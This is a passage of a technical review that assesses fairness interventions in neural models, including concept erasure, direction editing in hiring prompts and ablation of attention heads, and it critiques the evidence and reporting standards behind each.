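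Nonlinear classifiers can also recover information that LEACE makes inaccessible to linear ones. He and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models, including CLIP. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. After LEACE, linear classifiers reached only 0.538 to 0.554 on new photographs, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. An edit inside a transformer can therefore leave information that later nonlinear layers could use.

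In a fairness test on written biographies, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's summary vectors, which a linear classifier used to predict each person's profession. The classifier recognised different shares of the women and men in a profession, and erasing gender reduced the typical gap between those shares from 0.198 to 0.084. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier on the edited vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

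The equation for $m_1 - m_0$ suggests why much of the gap could remain. LEACE equalises the averages for women and men across all professions, whereas this test compares women and men in the same profession. Some professions in the data employ mostly women and others mostly men, so a classifier that still predicts professions generally can't give women and men equal average scores both overall and within each profession.

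Erasing information about an attribute can harm some groups more than others. In a study by He and colleagues, the researchers erased information about whether a chest X-ray shows a drainage tube, then trained a linear classifier to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with such a tube. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. A variant of LEACE that removes differences only among X-rays with the same diagnosis kept the AUROC at 0.865. That variant better matches the usual definition of a group gap, but fitting it requires labels for both the diagnosis and the attribute.

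### Editing a direction in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested affine concept editing on interview decisions. They gave language models 111 real résumés from information technology workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest that the candidate was Black or White, and male or female. Since nothing else changed, any difference in interview rates came from those signals.

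Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. These seemed to work in a simple setting, where racial gaps were below 2 percentage points in the four open models. But when Karvonen and Marks added details such as a company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. The models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11.

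They took the race and gender directions from a separate set of short, synthetic decision scenarios and edited the residual stream of the four open models at every layer and every token. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership in a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from scenarios that signalled race in other ways.

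This is good evidence that replacing a direction's value with a mean can work as a debiasing method. The edit changes the whole residual stream at every layer, so an unedited head has little opportunity to restore the signal along that direction. Karvonen and Marks also measured the interview rates themselves, which was just as important because their edit doesn't have LEACE's guarantee. They divide each coordinate of the difference between group averages by its standard deviation and use the result as the direction, so removing it doesn't generally make the averages equal.

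The table shows the edit's effect on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on the overall share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, in points | Acceptance rate before | Acceptance rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

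Karvonen and Marks say the changes in acceptance rates come mainly from correcting bias. That seems unlikely for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. Even if its race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would have added only about 12 points to the average. The edit probably also made the model more lenient overall, much as the retained +0.6 moved the boundary between "doctor" and "nurse". The résumés have no agreed correct decisions, so the experiment can show that the models treated the groups more equally, but not that they chose better candidates.

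The replacement value mattered here too. In preliminary tests, setting the directions to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral, but the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers. Setting them to the midpoint avoided this, presumably because it preserved an offset that later layers rely on.

### Averaging race and averaging everything

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, compared the narrow and broad versions of mean replacement. They gave the small model Gemma 2B Instruct made-up job applicants whose names suggested one of four races. They trained a search procedure to find a 500-dimensional part of the model's 2,048-dimensional internal vector that represents race. Swapping this part between two applicants was meant to affect the decision in the same way as swapping their names.

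The bias score is based on the yes-or-no decisions for four applicants with identical qualifications but names suggesting different races. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions, multiplied by 100 and averaged over sets of qualifications. A score of 0 means race never changed the decision, and the maximum is 50. Each replacement was at the last token of the prompt, in one layer.

| Replacement in the hiring task | Bias score | Difference between the highest and lowest acceptance rates, in points | Average acceptance rate |
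|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.55 | 7.5 | 64.4% |
| Race part replaced with its average | 5.31 | 1.5 | 66.7% |
| Whole vector replaced with its average | 29.30 | 13.5 | 40.6% |
| Race part deleted | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Averaging the whole vector is more like mean-ablating a head, though it affects far more of the model. It removed every difference between applicants at that point, yet racial differences in the decisions grew. Information about the name and qualifications was still available to later layers from earlier tokens, but those layers had to combine it with an average that matched no particular applicant. Some of the rise in the bias score may come from inconsistency rather than a preference for one race, but the gap between acceptance rates also widened.

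Averaging only the race part worked much better, although it could overshoot. In a similar university admissions task, the model originally accepted 62.0% of White and 49.75% of Black applicants. After the edit, it accepted 57.5% and 62.75%, so the gap between them shrank and reversed.

Deleting the race part from the hiring model produced a perfect bias score because the model rejected everyone. Nguyen and Tan got a similar result when they found the race part with one admissions prompt and averaged it in another that listed the same facts as bullet points. The bias score fell from 9.50 to 3.11, but the average acceptance rate fell from 40.9% to 3.75%.

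A debiasing method must therefore be judged by how useful the model's output is as well as by the gap between groups. Silencing a whole head could meet this standard if it narrowed the chosen gap on new data without making the model's decisions worse.

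## What happened when head ablation was used to reduce bias

Several research groups have ablated attention heads to make a model fairer, and most report gains. Some used mean ablation, while others set whole heads to zero or removed only part of a head's output. The evidence for mean ablation comes from CLIP and one language model.

### Mean ablation in CLIP

Yeo and colleagues' debiasing method, Locate-Then-Correct, targets a known false association, such as CLIP's tendency to classify a bird photographed over water as a waterbird. They collect labelled photographs that break the association and identify the heads that contribute most when CLIP misclassifies these photographs and when it classifies them correctly. They label heads that contribute more when CLIP is wrong as spurious and those that contribute more when it is right as class heads.

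The method mean-ablates the spurious heads and strengthens the class heads. For the second step, GPT-4o lists visual differences between the classes, and CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction $u$. The output $z$ of each class head then becomes

$$z + \frac{\langle z, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}\,u,$$

which doubles its component along $u$.

In an earlier method by Gandelsman and colleagues, a person reads each head's TextSpan descriptions and decides which heads to ablate. Yeo and colleagues reran it for comparison. The table gives the accuracy of three sizes of CLIP on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land birds and waterbirds against land and water backgrounds.

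| Intervention | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Mean-ablating the spurious heads | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Ablating heads chosen with TextSpan | 62.3% | 61.8% | 58.7% |
| Strengthening the class heads | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Mean-ablating and strengthening | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Mean-ablating and strengthening random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

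Mean ablation alone raised accuracy by between 7 and 13 points. Strengthening the class heads raised it more on every model without silencing any heads, and adding mean ablation then gained only another 6.0, 1.7 and 1.6 points. These results led Yeo and colleagues to call ablation insufficient by itself, as silencing a head that favours the wrong class adds no evidence for the right one.

The last row is a poor control for ablation because it combines both changes, and strengthening the wrong heads could account for the whole drop. Yeo and colleagues also found no difference between mean and zero ablation, which suggests that the average output of the spurious heads hardly favoured either class.

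A second dataset, CounterAnimal, shows animals in unusual surroundings and offers CLIP 1,000 possible labels. TextSpan-guided ablation lowered accuracy on it for all three models, by 1.3 to 3.6 points. Yeo and colleagues point out that most heads a person picks this way encode the background, so ablating them removes the model's knowledge of it. On Waterbirds, their own method seemed to find heads that link backgrounds to bird classes, but for gender they could not separate heads that encode gender from heads that link it to a class.

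The gender bias test used artificial images of women and men in 177 occupations, 25 for choosing the heads and the other 152 for measuring the result. Mean ablation alone narrowed the average accuracy gap between women and men in all three models, from 16.3 to 10.9 points in ViT-B/16, from 12.9 to 10.7 in ViT-L/14 and from 15.2 to 12.4 in ViT-H/14. The tables list these gaps without the separate accuracies for women and men, so they don't show whether CLIP got better at recognising one gender or worse at recognising the other.

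Yeo and colleagues also report the gap for the ten most biased occupations, and here the random heads did surprisingly well.

| Intervention | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Mean-ablating the spurious heads | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Mean-ablating and strengthening random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |
| Mean-ablating and strengthening the chosen heads | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |

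Changing random heads narrowed these gaps more than mean-ablating the chosen ones. One likely reason is that the ten occupations had the most extreme gaps in the unmodified model, so almost any disturbance would tend to shrink them. The average over all occupations avoids this problem, and on that measure changing random heads did worse than mean-ablating the chosen heads on all three models.

A final test reused the gender heads on FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces, with no further tuning. CLIP retrieved the 1,000 best matches for phrases such as "a photo of a smart person". If $r_g$ is the share of those faces that belong to gender $g$, the skew is

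$$100 \times \max_g \,\log\frac{r_g}{1/2},$$

averaged over ten adjectives. Equal numbers of women and men give a skew of 0.

| Heads ablated | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 30.1 | 13.3 |
| Chosen by Locate-Then-Correct | 16.8 | 26.2 | 12.0 |
| Chosen with TextSpan | 16.8 | 26.2 | 13.9 |

With natural logarithms, a skew of 31.3 means that one gender makes up about 68% of the retrieved faces, and a skew of 16.8 means about 59%. In ViT-H/14 the share fell only from about 57% to 56%. Because nothing else changed in this test, it is good evidence that mean ablation can reduce a bias on images unlike those used to choose the heads. It is also evidence that how much ablation helps depends heavily on the model. The small changes in the larger models are hard to interpret without a comparison with ablating random heads.

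### Mean ablation in a language model

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) is a study of prompting that includes a small test of mean ablation on Mistral 7B. The researchers used WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how often the model linked a male pronoun to it and how often it linked a female one. The selection bias is the average absolute difference between these two rates.

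Researchers ranked the model's 1,024 heads by how differently each attended to correct and incorrect pronoun-occupation pairs, then replaced the top heads' outputs with their means. In some sentences the grammar determines which occupation the pronoun refers to, and only these have a correct answer.

| Heads set to their means | Bias, ambiguous sentences | Bias, clear sentences | Average bias | Accuracy when the answer fits the stereotype | Accuracy when it doesn't |
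|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.72% | 22.40% | 34.06% | 95.96% | 73.61% |
| 1 | 44.70% | 18.25% | 31.46% | 97.47% | 79.29% |
| 5 | 42.78% | 13.05% | 27.83% | 97.73% | 84.85% |
| 10 | 41.54% | 12.66% | 26.95% | 96.46% | 84.09% |
| 20 | 44.78% | 17.19% | 30.97% | 96.09% | 78.91% |

With ten heads ablated, bias fell and accuracy rose on both kinds of clear sentence. The reduction in bias therefore can't be a side effect of damaging the model, which makes this one of the best results for mean ablation as a debiasing method. But bias fell by more than two-fifths in clear sentences and by less than a tenth in ambiguous ones, where the model has little to rely on besides the stereotype. The ablation may have helped the model follow the grammar more than it weakened the stereotype.

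Ablating 20 heads instead of 10 undid more than half of the improvement, so ablating more "biased" heads does not always make a model fairer. The second 10 may have included heads that offset bias or helped with grammar.

Sivakumar and colleagues ranked and tested the heads on the same benchmark, chose the best of four group sizes, and did not compare the results with those from ablating random heads. The same model showed a much lower bias, 16.39%, with a prompting technique that first asks the question with neutral placeholders. The comparison is only rough, because the prompting test used multiple-choice questions, while the ablation test compared the probabilities of the two occupations as continuations.

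### Removing part of a head

Editing only part of a head's output should do less damage than silencing the whole head. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, tested this on four small language models with a method called ROBIN. It ranks heads by how strongly the model's loss responds to their attention weights on pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" and "she". For each of the top heads, it collects the differences between the head's outputs on the two sentences and finds the four directions that account for most of them. If the rows of $V$ are those directions, the head's output $x$ becomes

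$$x' = x - V^\top V x .$$

The edit sets the output along those four directions to zero, not to its mean, and leaves the other 60 dimensions unchanged.

Jahan compared this with zeroing the same number of whole heads. The WinoBias gap here is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the two pronouns. Lower is better for both the gap and perplexity.

| Model | Gap: original | Gap: 20 heads zeroed | Gap: ROBIN on 20 heads | Perplexity: original | Perplexity: 20 heads zeroed | Perplexity: ROBIN on 20 heads |
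|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

Zeroing heads left a smaller gap than ROBIN did in DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2, but it nearly doubled DistilBERT's perplexity and more than doubled DistilGPT-2's. ROBIN achieved most of that reduction while raising perplexity by about 7%. The two methods ranked heads slightly differently, but their lists shared at least 15 of 20 heads, so the type of edit probably explains most of the difference in perplexity.

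The gap is a weak measure of bias because it can shrink when an ablation damages the model. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 30% and "she" 10%, a gap of 20 points. If an ablation halves both probabilities, the gap falls to 10 points, although "he" is still three times as likely as "she". This may explain some of the apparent success of zeroing heads in the two distilled models.

Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result, and acknowledges that this favours the method. A second benchmark, StereoSet, measures how often a model prefers the stereotype in a pair of sentences, so 50% is neutral. ROBIN moved this score slightly further from neutral on BERT, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2.

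Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, intervened on even smaller units. They zeroed sparse autoencoder features in the residual stream of the language model Gemma-2-9B, rather than ablating heads. They argue that zeroing a feature in a well-trained autoencoder is equivalent to mean-ablating the underlying activations. The model matched names with races and genders, where demographic information is relevant, and professions with races, genders and levels of education.

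Removing features that influenced the model's answers about gender and names cut gender bias across professions by 6.1% and slightly improved accuracy on names. The equivalent edit for race cut racial bias by 34.2% but lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. When Shan and Mueller removed the features that most influenced answers about education, however, bias in those answers rose by 75.5%. The model began answering "Bachelor's degree" for almost every profession, which moved its answers further from US labour statistics. Removing features chosen for their correlation with education levels instead reduced the same bias by 30.7%.

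The averages also hid changes in opposite directions. Removing the race features moved the model's answers closer to an even split between races for engineers and sheriffs, but further from one for janitors and carpenters. Even a precise edit can therefore redistribute bias, much as silencing four heads in CLIP did.

### Zeroing whole heads

In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) looked for heads behind national stereotypes. They trained a new token to stand for a stereotyped country, which made the bias easier to trace, and then zeroed the heads that pushed the model most strongly towards the stereotyped answer. Another language model scored the results from 0 (no stereotype) to 3 (highly stereotypical).

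The main results combine ablation with a prompt that asks the model to avoid stereotypes, so they overstate what ablation does alone. In a separate test without that prompt, zeroing 12 selected heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 1.49 to 1.14. Zeroing 12 random heads lowered it to 1.22, about three-quarters of the same reduction. In the other four models, zeroing random heads produced 30% to 44% of the reduction from zeroing selected heads. The selected heads did matter more, but without the random-head control, the full reduction would have seemed specific to them.

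In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. The models chose a group far more often when told to answer directly than when told to think step by step. Han and colleagues proposed that answering directly activates a small set of biased heads, and their method, DiffHeads, tries to find and zero them.

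DiffHeads uses a language model to sort answers into fair and unfair. It scores each head by how strongly its output points in the same direction as a reference vector taken from the answer. It then zeroes the heads that rank near the top for unfair answers but not for fair ones. The table gives the percentage of unfair answers in single-question and two-turn conversations.

| Model and conversation | Direct: original | Direct: random heads | Direct: DiffHeads | Step by step: original | Step by step: random heads | Step by step: DiffHeads |
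|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one turn | 57.93 | 68.07 | 28.47 | 22.07 | 21.60 | 14.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one turn | 31.73 | 27.67 | 10.80 | 3.53 | 3.93 | 2.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two turns | 47.53 | 65.87 | 18.67 | 26.47 | 31.80 | 15.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two turns | 83.07 | 85.27 | 53.60 | 5.93 | 7.60 | 2.20 |

Adding up the four rows gives the headline reductions of 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for step-by-step ones. Zeroing random heads made six of the eight results worse.

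These are large effects on 2,516 questions, but the judge counts a refusal to choose as fair, so an ablation that made the model vague or evasive would look like a success. Han and colleagues answer this objection with BBQ, a benchmark where the model must pick the unbiased option from a list. Unfairness on BBQ fell from 13.56 to 5.45, which is better evidence than the main result. It still isn't conclusive, because the unbiased option on many BBQ questions is that the answer can't be known, and a model that had only become less willing to commit would also choose that option more often.

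According to the abstract, DiffHeads does not harm the model's usefulness. The wording in the main text is more careful: usefulness is "largely preserved". In the tests, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 4.17 points for Llama and 1.82 for Qwen, and accuracy on general knowledge fell by 6.65 and 2.25 points respectively.

In the preliminary experiment behind the idea of biased heads, Han and colleagues zeroed suspected heads in Qwen and recorded the absolute change in unfairness, which reached 18 for direct answers and 60 for step-by-step ones. An absolute change can't show whether the model became fairer, but they describe both changes as increases in unfairness, which would count against zeroing these heads as a remedy.

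### An audit of the DiffHeads design

Alam rebuilt the DiffHeads procedure for the same two models and clearly reproduced the behaviour that motivated it, but the results did not support the claims about heads. When the models answered directly, 80.0% of Qwen's classifiable answers and 77.8% of Llama's were unfair, compared with 22.5% and 16.7% when they reasoned step by step.

The description of DiffHeads doesn't specify whether the reference vector should come from the model's final layer or the head's own layer. Alam tried both, which gave two sets of ten heads for each model. Alam then zeroed each set while the model answered 80 new questions. The percentages below exclude answers that Alam's procedure couldn't classify as fair or unfair.

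| Model and source of the reference vector | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unclassifiable after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen, same layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 of 80 |
| Llama, same layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 of 80 |
| Llama, final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 of 80 |

None of the first three sets reduced unfairness, and the second made it significantly worse. The fourth seems to have reduced it by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the answers were unclassifiable. Alam had set a limit of 20% and so excluded this result.

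Based on the reported rates, Llama gave 51 unfair answers, 21 fair ones and 8 unclassifiable ones before the ablation. Afterwards it gave 32 unfair answers, 23 fair ones and 25 unclassifiable ones. Unfair answers fell by 19 but fair ones rose by only two, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from answers that no longer made a classifiable choice. If Alam had counted every unclassifiable answer as "not unfair", the share of unfair answers would have fallen from 64% to 40%, making the damage look like an even larger reduction in bias.

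Zeroing random heads produced widely varying results. Alam zeroed ten layer-matched random sets of heads in each model and discarded the sets that produced too many unclassifiable answers. The unfair share ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 across the nine remaining sets for Qwen, and from 0.603 to 0.886 across the eight for Llama. At least one random set therefore reduced Qwen's unfairness more than either selected set did. A single random baseline, like the one in the DiffHeads experiments, could have fallen anywhere in these ranges.

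The prompts included a role that encouraged the model to choose a group. Removing the role lowered Qwen's unfair share on 61 questions about protected groups from 96.7% to 18.0%, while zeroing the selected heads didn't change it.

Alam also investigated what the head-selection scores measure. At first they seemed to track answer length, because declining to choose a group takes more words than choosing one. Ranking heads by answer length, without using the fairness labels, gave almost the reverse of the fairness ranking in Qwen, with a correlation of −0.950. Several further comparisons agreed with this explanation.

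Alam then ruled it out with an experiment that put the same 60 questions to Qwen with four prompts, asking for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, a detailed explanation or one short sentence. Among the one-sentence answers, length explained only 1% of the variance in the score. Across all the answers, the choice of prompt explained 64%, more than the 52% that length and the fairness label explained together. The prompts differed in wording and format as well as requested length, so it isn't clear which property was responsible.

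Among the one-sentence answers, the score did rise with unfairness. But in 59 of 60 cases, these answers either named one of the groups and were unfair, or named none and were not unfair. A head that helps write the word "men" would therefore get the same score as a head that carries a stereotype about men. Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers would be one way to avoid this, since the model would not have to write anything.

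Alam's audit tested the models on 80 questions, while Han and colleagues collected 2,516 for evaluation. Eighty is too few to detect a small improvement, but enough to detect a halving of unfairness. To find the heads, Alam used 60 questions and Han and colleagues used 100 samples, not the 2,516 that Alam attributes to them. Alam also wrote a new set of questions, compressed the models to 4-bit precision, scored only the first 64 tokens of each answer, and had to guess how many heads to rank because the original doesn't give the number.

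The judges differed too. Alam replaced the language-model judge with rules applied to the first 250 characters of an answer, which agreed with one human annotator on 86.7% of 120 answers. The published version of the original paper reports a validation of its judge, although Alam writes that the original reported none. Five annotators labelled 200 answers, and the judge agreed with their majority on 97% of direct answers and 91% of step-by-step ones.

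Before ablation, Qwen gave unfair direct answers to 76.2% of Alam's test questions but only 31.7% of Han and colleagues' single-turn questions, and this difference is unexplained. If Alam's role-play prompts made the model much more likely to choose a group, zeroing ten heads might not have been enough to counteract them. A positive control in the audit did produce a clear effect, which makes it less likely that the test was too insensitive.

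Alam did not check the reconstruction against the original code, which Han and colleagues say they have released. The best way to settle the disagreement would be to run that code on both sets of questions, with many random sets of heads for comparison and a count of unclassifiable answers. For now, the audit is strong evidence that DiffHeads, as described in the paper, doesn't reliably identify heads whose removal reduces bias. It is weaker evidence that the original figures are wrong, and it doesn't show that no such heads exist.

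### What a mitigation claim should report

Most of these problems would have been visible in a fuller report of the same experiments. A claim that ablating heads reduces bias should come with at least the following:

- The gap between groups before and after the ablation, with its sign, for each class. An average of absolute gaps hides reversals. Changes also need reporting when they favour the group that was already ahead.
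- The error rate of each group in each class. These rates show whether a gap closed because one group's results improved or because the other's got worse, and whether errors moved to another class.
- The quality of the output on the same inputs that measure bias. This includes the number of broken or unclassifiable answers and how the bias score treats them. Tests of general ability belong here too, but they can't replace this check, because a model can solve mathematics problems well and still give unusable answers to questions about social groups.
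- The full range of results from at least ten layer-matched random sets. Yeo, Han and Islam and their colleagues each gave only one result for random heads per model and test.
- A second measure of bias that played no part in choosing the heads, applied to new data. FairFace did this for Locate-Then-Correct, and BBQ went some way towards it for DiffHeads. StereoSet did it for ROBIN and didn't confirm the improvement.
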